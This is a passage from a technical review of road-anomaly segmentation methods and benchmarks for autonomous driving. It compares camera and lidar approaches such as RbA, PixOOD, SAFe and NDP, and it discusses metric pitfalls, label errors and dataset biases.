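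The team measured both abilities on ACDC-POC, a set of 200 real images of bad weather and night scenes to which an image generator added unknown objects. An ordinary DeepLabv3+ network had an mIoU of 46.9% and a pixel AP of 3.9%. Training with random colour changes and blur raised the mIoU to 48.6% but cut the pixel AP to 2.1%. RPL, an outlier-exposure method, raised the pixel AP to 77.8% and left the mIoU at 46.4%. The generated objects may contain editing traces that make them easier to find, but the results still show that improving one ability need not improve the other.

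The team's own method generates training images that contain unknown objects and also change the weather, lighting and appearance of known objects. Training then compares the anomaly scores u of pairs of pixels with the penalty

max(λ − (u₁ − u₂), 0),

which disappears once u₁ exceeds u₂ by the margin λ. Pixels of unknown objects must score higher than both ordinary and altered pixels of known classes. A third penalty keeps the altered pixels close to the ordinary ones.

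The 2024 team also tested how much changes in scenery contributed. On RoadAnomaly, a network trained on generated images with only new objects had a pixel AP of 83.7%, compared with 90.2% when the images varied both objects and scenery. Scenery still mattered for this newer network, but it accounted for a much smaller part of the total than it did for PEBAL.

### Small and distant objects

The average anomaly covers about 4% of the image in RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.13% in the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. Chan and colleagues sorted the objects in both of their benchmark tracks into eight groups by size and found that methods did not flag a single pixel of many of the smallest objects.

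Some of these objects would be difficult for any camera-based method. Chan and colleagues also tested their methods on LiDAR guided Small Obstacle, an Indian dataset meant for systems that combine several sensors. Many of its camera images are dark or blurred, and some obstacles are barely visible. Even the best method, SynBoost, missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 obstacles at an overlap threshold of 0.25. This result is weak evidence of how methods handle unknown classes.

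CODA can also be used to check how detectors perform on classes they know. For pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, the supplement by Li and colleagues reports that the six standard detectors trained on SODA10M had an average recall of 25% to 39% on large objects but only 1% to 7% on medium-sized ones. Scores for small objects range from 0% to 70% across detectors, which suggests that CODA contains very few of them.

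Object size cannot explain all the low scores, though. Obstacles take up a similar share of the image in Lost and Found (0.08% on average) and RoadObstacle21 (0.10%), but the dropout method had a pixel AP of 36.2% on Lost and Found and 3.7% on RoadObstacle21. The difference in chance level is much too small to explain this gap, so scenery is the more likely cause. On RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are largest, maximum softmax was still only about twice as good as guessing.

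### Label errors

Chan and colleagues cleaned the Lost and Found test set by removing images in which the obstacles are children or bicycles, which Cityscapes networks are already trained to recognize, and images with invalid annotations. This reduced the set from 1,203 to 1,043 images and cut the number of outlined obstacles by about 8%, from 1,864 to 1,709.

Labeling errors on this scale can make FPR95 much worse while reducing pixel AP only slightly. If 8% of the pixels labeled anomalous belong to children, a network that gives those pixels low anomaly scores but catches all the others has 92% recall. FPR95 is measured at 95% recall, so the threshold must drop far enough to include some of the children, which may mean flagging much of the road as well.

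The weak methods still performed poorly when the labels were correct. On the cleaned Lost and Found images, maximum softmax found 134 of the 1,709 obstacles at an overlap limit of 0.5, and maximised entropy found 928. The images were taken in clear weather with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so unfamiliar conditions are unlikely to explain the misses either. Many of the obstacles are small, but a vehicle still has to detect them.

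Chan and colleagues found another kind of error in BDD-Anomaly, where annotators had wrongly labelled ordinary objects as trains or bicycles, which count as anomalies in that dataset. A method that correctly treats such an object as normal is marked wrong. They left the dataset out of their experiments and did not measure how much these errors affect the scores.

### Pasted objects and familiar animals

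Other flaws make methods look better than they are. In Fishyscapes Web, for example, the pasting was less convincing in the March 2019 version than in the June 2019 version, for which Blum and colleagues added blur, changed the colour matching and imitated overexposure with a glow. The table gives pixel AP in percent.

| Method | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Maximum softmax | 17.7 | 17.8 |
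| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 27.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours among features | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 |
| Embedding density, weighted layers | 73.2 | 40.4 |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 78.9 | 41.9 |

The last version of embedding density flags a pixel only if its features are rare in every layer. It led the March comparison but lost almost half its score in June, and its FPR95 rose from 9.3% to 47.1%. All the methods that look for rare features got worse, while the others stayed about the same or improved.

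The pasted objects changed as well, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. But if the June objects had been harder to recognise as unknown, the other methods' scores should have fallen too. More likely, the rare-feature methods had partly been detecting the pasting, for instance a sharp cut-out in a slightly blurred street scene. Blum and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that these methods are sensitive to visual appearance. On the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the version that led in March scored only 4.3%.

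The choice of objects can also raise scores. Of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21, 59 have only animals as anomalies. Maximised entropy, the leading method in the 2021 comparison, had a pixel AP of 92.2% on these images, 79.0% on images with only unusual vehicles and 51.6% on those with other objects such as cones and tents. Chan and colleagues consider the vehicles, which include jet skis and rickshaws, especially challenging. But the method had also trained on objects from COCO as stand-ins for anomalies. COCO is a set of everyday photographs that includes many cows, sheep and elephants, so the training had probably covered some of the same kinds of animals. The method might have scored lower on a test set with fewer animals and more lost cargo.

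## Have newer methods closed the gap on these benchmarks?

The best pixel scores on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan are now close to the maximum. The leading method of 2021 had a pixel AP of about 85% on each track. By September 2026, the highest published scores were 96.6% on the anomaly track and 95.5% on the obstacle track. Scores on the small real objects of Fishyscapes Lost & Found have also risen, but they are lower and harder to compare.

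Most figures in the table come from comparisons in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), both of which also present their own methods. The RoadAnomaly score for maximised entropy comes from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages.

| Date | Method | Main change | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 | RoadAnomaly AP |
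|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Maximised entropy | Outlier exposure | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.9 |
| 2022 | PEBAL | Outlier exposure | 49.1 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 45.1 |
| 2023 | RbA | Masks | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 | 85.4 |
| 2023 | Mask2Anomaly | Masks | 88.7 | 14.6 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 79.7 |
| 2024 | UNO | Masks | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| 2024 | MultiShiftSeg | Generated training images | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 | 90.2 |
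| 2024 | PixOOD | Pretrained backbone | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 | 66.4 or 96.4 |
| 2025 | UEM | Pretrained backbone | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 92.9 |
| July 2026 | LARAD | Pretrained backbone and masks | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 | 94.1 |
| September 2026 | SAFe | Pretrained backbone | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 | 93.7 |

Scores have risen most on the RoadAnomaly web photographs. On the public validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the best score in the 2021 comparison was 64.9%, and Delić and colleagues reached 89.1% in 2026 by adding a clean-up step to UNO.

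### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a segmentation network with examples on which it should be unsure. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) presents the version that led both tracks in 2021 under the name maximised entropy.

They started with a DeepLabv3+ network already trained on Cityscapes. For stand-in anomalies they used COCO photographs, leaving out every image that contained a Cityscapes class such as a person or a car. This left 46,751 images. In each of four rounds of retraining, they mixed 297 of these images, chosen at random, with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The training minimises

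L = (1 − λ) · average over Cityscapes of [−ln p_y] + λ · average over COCO of [−(1/K) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)],

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ, here 0.9, is the weight on the COCO images. The Cityscapes term is the usual training loss. The COCO term is smallest when all K probabilities are equal, so it penalises any confident answer on a stand-in object.

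In the softmax example, the tiger's class probabilities of 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7% would give a COCO term of 2.40. The term would be at its minimum, 1.10, if the three classes were equally likely. After training, the entropy of the probabilities is the anomaly score.

Greater sensitivity also produces more false alarms. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk therefore trained a simple statistical model to discard flagged regions that looked like errors, based on features such as their size and entropy. Together, the two steps cut detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline.

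Later teams cut objects out of COCO images and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes instead of using whole photographs. PEBAL was trained this way, but its pixel AP on the obstacle track was only 5.0%, so outlier exposure did not guarantee good results.

### Regions that no known class claims

The next large gain came from networks that classify regions instead of single pixels. Mask2Former, the most common of these, works as follows:

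1. The network has a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, typically 100.
2. Each query n produces a mask M_n, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for belonging to that query's region. It also produces class probabilities P_n for the region as a whole.
3. For each pixel, the network adds up the support for class k over all queries: L_k = P₁(k)·M₁ + … + P_N(k)·M_N.
4. It labels the pixel with the class that has the largest L_k.

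The mask values at a pixel do not have to add up to one. A pixel can therefore have almost no support for any class, which softmax over single pixels does not allow. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, short for "rejected by all", turned this into an anomaly score:

RbA = −[tanh(L₁) + … + tanh(L_K)].

The tanh function maps positive values to the range from 0 to 1. A score near zero, the highest possible, means that the pixel has little support from any known class. The table uses made-up values to compare this score with one based only on the best-supported class.

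| Pixel shows | Support for known classes | RbA | 1 − highest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | Car 0.95 | −0.74 | 0.05 |
| Edge between a car and the road | Car 0.50, road 0.50 | −0.92 | 0.50 |
| Tyre in the lane | Road 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

Both scores identify the tyre as an anomaly. The score based on one class also makes the edge of the car look anomalous, whereas RbA adds the two moderate values, so the edge scores as normal. This removes many of the thin false alarms that older methods produced along object boundaries.

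RbA assumes that the classes act like separate yes-or-no classifiers. To test this, Nayal and colleagues switched off every query except the one specialised in a given class. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes but fell for rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses, so the assumption holds only approximately.

RbA can also use outlier exposure. For each pixel of a pasted object, training adds the penalty

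[max(0, α − RbA)]²,

with α = 5, which pushes support for every known class towards zero. Nayal and colleagues retrained only 0.21% of the network's parameters and report no loss of accuracy on known classes. Earlier methods had often paid for better anomaly detection with a lower mIoU.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists RbA's results with and without training on the pasted objects. With them, pixel AP rose from 78.5% to 85.4% on RoadAnomaly and from 61.0% to 70.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. RbA was far ahead of PEBAL on RoadAnomaly even without the pasted objects, so they cannot explain most of its lead there. Some of that lead may come from Mask2Former being a stronger network in general, regardless of the anomaly score.

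Mask2Anomaly scores a pixel by its best-supported class, and changes the network's attention and training to separate known from unknown regions. He et al. added knowledge from the image-text model CLIP to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. Their pixel AP was higher than Mask2Anomaly's on the anomaly track (95.1% against 88.7%) but lower on the obstacle track (91.0% against 93.3%).

### Large pretrained backbones

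A backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into numerical features. Older backbones usually learned from class-labeled photographs. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from very large unlabeled image collections, and their features separate many kinds of objects that no driving dataset covers.

PixOOD relies on these features and needs no examples of anomalies. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

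1. DINOv2, which stays unchanged, calculates features for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels.
2. For each known class c, a small network rates how well the patch fits the class. PixOOD also measures the distance from the patch to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class.
3. It compares these two values with those of normal training patches. The result, F_c, is close to 1 for a typical member of the class and close to 0 for a very unusual one.
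4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest F_c, so a patch scores high only if it is unusual for every class.

SAFe estimates how probable a patch's features are under each known class. Delić and colleagues measured how much the backbone matters by changing only the pretraining of a ConvNeXt-L network. Pixel AP averaged over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets was 51.9% after pretraining on ordinary labelled photographs and 68.7% after DINOv3 pretraining. Combining the DINOv3-pretrained backbone with a second DINOv3 network raised the average to 82.5%.

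SAFe then outlines objects with SAM3, a large segmentation model, and averages the anomaly scores within each outline. It also uses SAM3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives these areas the lowest score in the image. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the two steps raised pixel AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. A few obstacles probably got very low scores because SAM3 merged them with their surroundings or labelled them as road.

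LARAD combines all three changes: a DINOv2 backbone, masks and outlier exposure. Mu and colleagues argue that pasting COCO objects into street scenes teaches a network to look for strange textures, so it may overlook a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the middle of the lane. They therefore moved objects already in Cityscapes onto the road and checked the results by hand, producing more than 6,000 training images. Adding these to the other training data raised pixel AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%.

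### What an FPR95 of 0.07% means in pixels

LARAD's FPR95 of 0.07% on the obstacle track is less negligible than it sounds, because the obstacles are also small. Each image has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million. Chan and colleagues report that 39.08% of these are normal road on average, or about 810,000 pixels, so a rate of 0.07% means about 570 road pixels per image are wrongly flagged. The average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, or about 2,070 pixels.

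| FPR95 | Falsely flagged road pixels per image | Compared with the average obstacle | Share of flagged pixels that are real obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 567 | About a quarter | 81% |
| 3% | 24,311 | Almost 12 times | 9% |

The leading method of 2021 had an FPR95 of 0.8%, which means it wrongly flagged about 6,500 normal pixels per image, the area of three average obstacles. The improvement to 0.07% is therefore large enough to matter in practice.

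The 567 pixels are an average over 327 images. They could form a thin fringe around real obstacles, which would be harmless, or a few large patches on wet or snowy roads, which could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. Component F1 would help distinguish these cases, but neither Mu and colleagues nor Delić and colleagues report it for the two tracks. SAFe's instance AP, which measures how well it outlines each obstacle separately, was only 41.7% on the obstacle images.

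### How reliable the rankings are

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. LARAD leads UNO on the anomaly track by 0.26 points, but the track has only 100 images, and a single animal that fills 40% of its image accounts for nearly 3% of the anomalous pixels. Performance on one large object can therefore change a method's score by more than the gap between the two methods.

The public sets that developers use for tuning have only 10 to 100 images each. Mu and colleagues compared versions of LARAD on RoadAnomaly, and Delić and colleagues compared versions of SAFe on RoadAnomaly and the Fishyscapes validation images. Their scores on those sets are likely to be somewhat higher than they would be on new images.

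SegmentMeIfYouCan gives better evidence because its labels are hidden, but almost a third of the anomaly track's images come from RoadAnomaly, so developers who tune a method on that dataset may also be tuning it on part of the hidden test. The version of a method also seems to matter, since Mu and colleagues list RbA at 90.9% on anomalies and 91.8% on obstacles, while Delić and colleagues list it at 94.5% and 95.1%.

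Maskomaly needs no retraining and has a pixel AP of 93.4% on the anomaly track, but its design is quite specific. Part of its score comes from four Mask2Former queries (numbers 31, 32, 49 and 83) that its developers selected because they responded to anomalies. When Yan and Elger ran it on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, its pixel AP was 17.2%.

Training on COCO images may also inflate scores on Fishyscapes Static. All twelve kinds of object in that dataset are also COCO classes, so a method trained on pasted COCO objects is tested on familiar classes, again pasted into images. PEBAL reached 92.1% on Fishyscapes Static but 58.8% on the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Yan and Elger also attribute the success of outlier exposure on Fishyscapes Static to its synthetic images.

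Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk note that their test objects came from separate datasets, but acknowledge that the test dogs share visual features with the cats in their training images. Methods without outlier exposure use no labelled stand-ins for anomalies, but their DINO backbones were probably trained on many photographs of animals and household objects. High scores on RoadAnomaly21, which contains many animals, may therefore overstate how well these methods would detect an object that is new to the whole system.

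Rankings also change from one dataset to another. LARAD has the best pixel AP on the anomaly track, but six of the eight other methods with obstacle scores in Mu and colleagues' comparison beat it on the obstacle track. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, they report an AP of 93.55% for PixOOD and 77.81% for LARAD, which has an FPR95 of 11.58%. They explain that LARAD's reliance on scene layout makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

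That comparison is doubtful, because Delić and colleagues report only 40.6% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The two teams also report different figures for RoadAnomaly, 96.4% from Mu and colleagues and 66.4% from Delić and colleagues. The lower figure fits better with PixOOD's 68.9% on the anomaly track, which shares images with RoadAnomaly. The results probably differ because the higher figures count only pixels on or near the road.

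Some comparisons may also mix validation and test scores. Mu and colleagues list 70.8% for RbA and 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Yan and Elger give the same 70.8% for RbA on the validation images, but 69.4% for Mask2Anomaly. If the 46.0% comes from the hidden test set, the two methods may perform about equally well.

### Scoring the whole image

The obstacle track and the original Lost and Found dataset score only the road and the objects on it. A vehicle's camera also captures buildings, trees and sky. In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues included these areas in the scoring when they tested a smaller version of PixOOD on the 1,203 Lost and Found test frames.

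| Backbone | Pixel AP, road only | FPR95, road only | Pixel AP, full frame | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

Obstacles make up about 0.12% of all pixels in these images, so a pixel AP of 0.20% is less than twice the chance level. Both tests use the same obstacles and the same threshold, which catches 95% of obstacle pixels. At that threshold, the DINOv2 version flagged 1.81% of the road but, by calculation, about 83% of everything else.

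De Martino and colleagues conclude that the standard protocol overestimates performance in real use. They describe the Lost and Found labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues note that the annotators labelled only the road and the obstacles. The full-frame test therefore treats everything else as normal, including any bins or other unknown objects beside the road. Such objects could not fill 83% of the surroundings, so they explain little of the sharp drop in performance.

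The size of the performance drop may be specific to this version of PixOOD. Delić and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 8.9% for PixOOD on the Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found images, where annotators did label most of the background. That false-alarm rate is still high, but far below 70%.

A developer could reasonably ignore alarms in the sky or on house fronts. But the benchmark's road area comes from human labels, while a vehicle has to find the road itself. If the vehicle's road detector leaves a gap around a fallen crate, a filter that keeps only alarms on the road could also remove the correct alarm for the crate.

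### Speed and image resolution

Some of the most accurate methods are far too slow for driving. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 200 metres. SAM3 accounts for three-quarters of that time. LARAD processes about 14 images per second on a powerful desktop card. Mu and colleagues list about 5 per second for RbA on different hardware.

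De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD fast enough for a vehicle. They used the smallest DINOv2 model, moved the final scoring step from the CPU to the GPU, and replaced most of that step's calculations with a table of precomputed results. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for vehicles and robots, their version processes 75 images per second, well above their target of 25. The original software processed about 4 per second with the same model.

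These speeds are for images reduced to 640 pixels wide, whereas the road-only score of 87.46% is for images 2,048 pixels wide. At the smaller size, an obstacle six pixels tall in the original image shrinks to two pixels, a small fraction of a 14-pixel patch. De Martino and colleagues don't report Lost and Found accuracy at that size, but they tested different resolutions on railway images with artificially inserted obstacles. Reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered pixel AP from 43.6% to 39.5% with DINOv2, and from 56.8% to 10.6% with DINOv3. At 896 pixels wide, the DINOv2 version scored 46.8% and still processed about 35 images per second on the Jetson.

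## Do the gains hold on newer datasets?

Methods that score above 90% on SegmentMeIfYouCan usually do much worse when the task, sensor or place changes, although later work has recovered part of the loss. Five newer datasets make these changes. OoDIS keeps the old photographs but scores each object separately. STU and DriveOSS use lidar, ISSU compares training on local images with training on Cityscapes, and ComsAmy adds bad weather.

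### Separate objects in the same images

For OoDIS, Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled 787 test images: 275 from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, 100 from RoadAnomaly21 and 412 from RoadObstacle21, including its night and extreme-weather scenes. The older labels treated touching objects as one region. Labelling each animal and box separately raised the number of anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 to 739, and some flocks contain several dozen sheep. The benchmark includes objects as small as 10 pixels. It scores only unknown objects, so it has no results for known classes.

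The team tested three methods that separate anomalies from one another:

- U3HS groups the pixels of uncertain regions by learned features.
- Mask2Anomaly treats each connected high-scoring region as one object and drops regions that overlap known objects.
- UGainS picks scattered points in the regions that RbA flags and passes them to SAM, a general segmentation model, which outlines the object at each point.

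The later SAFe uses SAM's successor, SAM3, in a similar way, replacing each flagged region with the outlines that best cover it. The table gives instance AP in percent. The average weights every image equally, and SAFe's average is calculated from its three scores.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
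| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| UGainS | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| SAFe (2026) | 32.6 | 17.7 | 41.7 | 35.5 |

SAFe's pixel AP is above 95% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, so the low scores do not come from unfamiliar scenery or a new camera. Part of the gap comes from the stricter measure, which requires nearly exact outlines. When an overlap of 50% is enough, Delić and colleagues report 66.7% on RoadObstacle21 but only 26.3% on RoadAnomaly21, where many animals stand close together. A car that only has to stop can treat a flock as one obstacle, but it needs separate outlines to predict where each animal will go.

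Small objects cause much of the remaining trouble. UGainS scored 34.4% on objects between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels but 8.5% on smaller ones. Mask2Anomaly scored 30.3% and 1.3% on the same size ranges. Objects look smaller when they are farther away, so these methods are weakest when a warning would be most useful.

Boxes proved harder to draw than outlines. UGainS averaged 11.1% for boxes, and on RoadObstacle21 it scored 8.1% for boxes, compared with 27.2% for outlines. A few stray pixels hardly change an outline's area but can move the edge of a box a long way. Allowing 100 boxes per image instead of 10 raised average recall only from 39.1% to 41.5%, so allowing more boxes would not have helped find many more objects.

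### From cameras to lidar

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), tests the same kind of hazard with lidar, so the network gives a class and an anomaly score to each point in the scan instead of each pixel. The team recorded the data from a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences with anomalies, placing objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. The other two show objects the team came across on public roads, including a bucket on a highway. Nineteen sequences are public for validation and 51 form a hidden test set.

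The team took unusual care to choose objects that were new to the networks. Driving datasets often have a leftover class for things like benches and bins, which appear in training images but are not scored. The researchers checked this class in their training data, along with the debris class of nuScenes, and chose objects that appear in neither. They also excluded leftover objects in the test scenes from scoring.

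Annotators labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark counts only those that have at least five lidar points and are within 50 metres, the limit of the labels in the main training dataset. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the scores exclude anomalies at the distances where a fast car would have to start braking.

STU measures both known classes and separate anomalies with panoptic quality (PQ):

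PQ = (average IoU of the objects found) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN),

where an object counts as found if its IoU exceeds 50%. A network trained only on SemanticKITTI, a German lidar dataset, had a PQ of 61.9% on that dataset's known classes and 42.8% on STU's normal scenes. Adding recordings from vehicles and roads more like STU's raised the second figure to 52.7%. More than half of the known-class loss was therefore a matter of training data.

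The first anomaly results were far lower. An ensemble of three networks had the best point AP, the lidar equivalent of pixel AP, with 6.9% on the validation scenes and 5.2% on the hidden test. These figures need a chance level for comparison. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, count 87,499 anomalous points among 193,879,969 in the validation scans, so the chance level is

87,499 / 193,879,969 ≈ 0.045%,

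or one point in about 2,200. The ensemble was thus more than 150 times better than guessing, although most of what it ranked highly was still normal.

RbA, which scores above 90% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, had a point AP of 0.8% and an FPR95 of 100% on the hidden test. The comparison is not perfectly fair because this version had no stand-in anomalies to train on, but its errors were often confident. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that the network labelled "other vehicle" with high certainty. Lidar captures shape but not colour or texture, and a typical anomaly in STU has fewer than 50 points.

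### What later lidar methods gained

The next improvements came from training on artificial anomalies. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the network K extra outputs n₁, …, n_K beside the K logits z₁, …, z_K for known classes. The anomaly score, which they call relative energy, is

ΔE = ln{[exp(n₁) + … + exp(n_K)] / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]}.

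If the known classes total 100 and the extra outputs total 5, the score is ln 0.05, or −3.0. If the extra outputs rise to 200, the score is 0.7. Training lowers the score on normal points and raises it on artificial ones.

The team makes the artificial anomalies by taking a patch of road points, pulling it together towards the sensor and lifting it by 25 to 75 cm. Point AP on the validation scenes was 10.7% with these anomalies, compared with 1.5% when the team used leftover objects from the training data instead.

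The same group, at the University of Melbourne, reported much better results in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). They shape the lumps with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. They also multiply each anomaly score by a learned weight meant to correct for the imbalance in lidar data, where road and buildings supply most of the points and bicycles very few. This "neural distribution prior" (NDP) reached a point AP of 74.2% on the validation scenes and 61.3% on the hidden test.

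Most of that gain remained without the prior, with point AP on the validation scenes still at 58.7%. The choice of stand-ins mattered more. With the prior in place, the new lumps alone gave 67.1%. Adding leftover objects as definite anomalies cut AP to 11.0%, while adding them with a milder penalty raised it from 67.1% to 74.2%. Leftover objects are mostly bins, lamps and parking meters, and a network that learns to flag those may learn little about detecting objects such as armchairs in the road.

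The object-level results are less impressive. The false-object counts in the table are calculated from the published recall and PQ components. "Largest logit" is a simple baseline that flags points where no known class has a high logit.

| Method | Point AP, validation | Point AP, test | FPR95, test | Objects found, test | False objects per real object, test | PQ, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
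| Largest logit | 2.0% | 1.0% | 81.5% | 26.1% | 23 | 1.8% |
| RbA | 1.6% | 0.8% | 100% | 24.0% | 14 | 2.7% |
| Ensemble | 6.9% | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | 2.0 | 8.8% |
| Relative energy | 10.7% | 10.2% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 9.7% |
| NDP | 74.2% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 0.4 | 25.0% |

NDP has sixty times the point AP of the largest-logit baseline but found no larger share of the objects. It does report far fewer false objects, about 0.4 per real object instead of 23. This matters a great deal because a car must not brake for nothing. The low recall may overstate the danger, because a few wrong points at the edge of a small object are enough to push its overlap below 50%. Li and colleagues name imprecise boundaries as the main weakness of their method.

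Even the point-level result leaves many false alarms. NDP's FPR95 on the validation scenes is 1.4%, which, using Zhang's counts, means about 1,400 normal points wrongly flagged per scan, compared with 42 anomalous points. At that threshold, only about 3% of the flagged points would belong to an anomaly.

### Adding cameras to lidar

ReinSeg, from November 2026, brings the cameras back in. It starts from LIDO, a lidar method that compares each point with typical features of the known classes and had a point AP of 27.5% on the validation scenes. ReinSeg divides the ground around the car into a grid. Each occupied cell searches the eight camera images for relevant content, which the system uses to correct the lidar features f of the points in that cell. A fixed limit keeps the correction small:

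‖Δf‖ ≤ 0.10 · ‖f‖.

Point AP rose to 35.7%, and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. Without the limit, point AP dropped to 18.4% and FPR95 rose to 77.8%, because the image content overrode the lidar features that the anomaly score depends on.

The cameras' contribution is less clear. Retraining LIDO on STU scans raised its point AP to 30.0%, and adding a correction module that used no images raised it to 33.0%. Images account for the remaining 2.7 of the 8.1 points gained. When Zhang and colleagues gave the finished system images from another part of the same drive, at least 25 metres away, point AP fell only to 35.0%. It should have fallen further if the system relied heavily on the object appearing in the camera image.

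NDP is more accurate than ReinSeg on STU. Its point AP is twice as high on the same validation scenes, though NDP trains on artificial anomalies throughout and ReinSeg's camera part does not. ReinSeg's published comparison leaves out NDP. ReinSeg's FPR95 is slightly better than the 11.6% listed there for relative energy learning, but slightly worse than the 9.6% that Li and colleagues report for the same method.

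In one of ReinSeg's control experiments, the whole network continued training on labelled normal scenes. This raised mIoU on known classes from 53.4% to 79.3% and point AP slightly, to 40.0%, but it also raised FPR95 from 10.6% to 51.8%. A developer who compared only mIoU would have chosen the version that flags about half of all normal points when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

### Known and unknown classes together

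Most anomaly benchmarks score known and unknown objects separately, although a car has to recognize both from the same output. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) scores them together. It contains 12,661 lidar frames with matching images from six cameras, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes. The other 33, from different places, also contain unknown objects such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes, some of them staged.

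Annotators labelled any object outside the 19 known classes as an anomaly if it stood on or right beside the drivable surface. Permanent fixtures away from the road, such as bus shelters, count as neither anomalous nor normal. Annotators kept all 19 class labels in the scenes with anomalies, so the same scan can test both anomaly detection and recognition of the known classes.

LIDO had the best known-class score of the six models tested. Its mIoU fell in two steps:

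| Test | mIoU on known classes |
|---|---|
| Normal scenes | 58.4% |
| Known classes in the scenes with anomalies | 41.0% |
| The same scenes, after points flagged as anomalies lose their class | 23.0% |

The first drop, of 17 points, probably comes from new places and a different mix of weather. Labels given to unknown objects don't affect it, because the score ignores anomalous points. The second drop comes from false alarms. Yan and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous points on validation scenes and then kept it fixed, as a developer would have to. At that threshold, LIDO removed so many correct labels that its known-class score nearly halved.

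Performance was worse on the anomalies themselves, with LIDO reaching an IoU of 1.07% for the anomaly class. Several models flagged nearly every point and scored about 0.3%, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance level because flagging every point gives an IoU equal to the share of anomalous points. RbA on a lidar network had the highest point AP, 12.6%, but its FPR95 was 100%. LIDO had the lowest FPR95, 32.7%, with a point AP of only 4.4%.

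LIDO had almost the same FPR95 on STU as on DriveOSS, but its point AP was six times as high on STU, even though anomalies are rarer there. The difference in AP must come from the top of the ranking, where some normal points in DriveOSS score higher than most of the real anomalies. None of the methods tested on DriveOSS used artificial anomalies in training, so these first results do not show how well NDP would perform there.

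On DriveOSS, cameras helped only in familiar places. Adding a front camera to one lidar network raised its mIoU from 35.0% to 48.4% on normal scenes but lowered it from 31.1% to 28.5% on scenes with anomalies. The camera also lowered point AP with all five anomaly scores compared. ReinSeg's strict limit on image corrections might prevent this, but nobody has reported testing it outside STU.

### Training on the wrong roads

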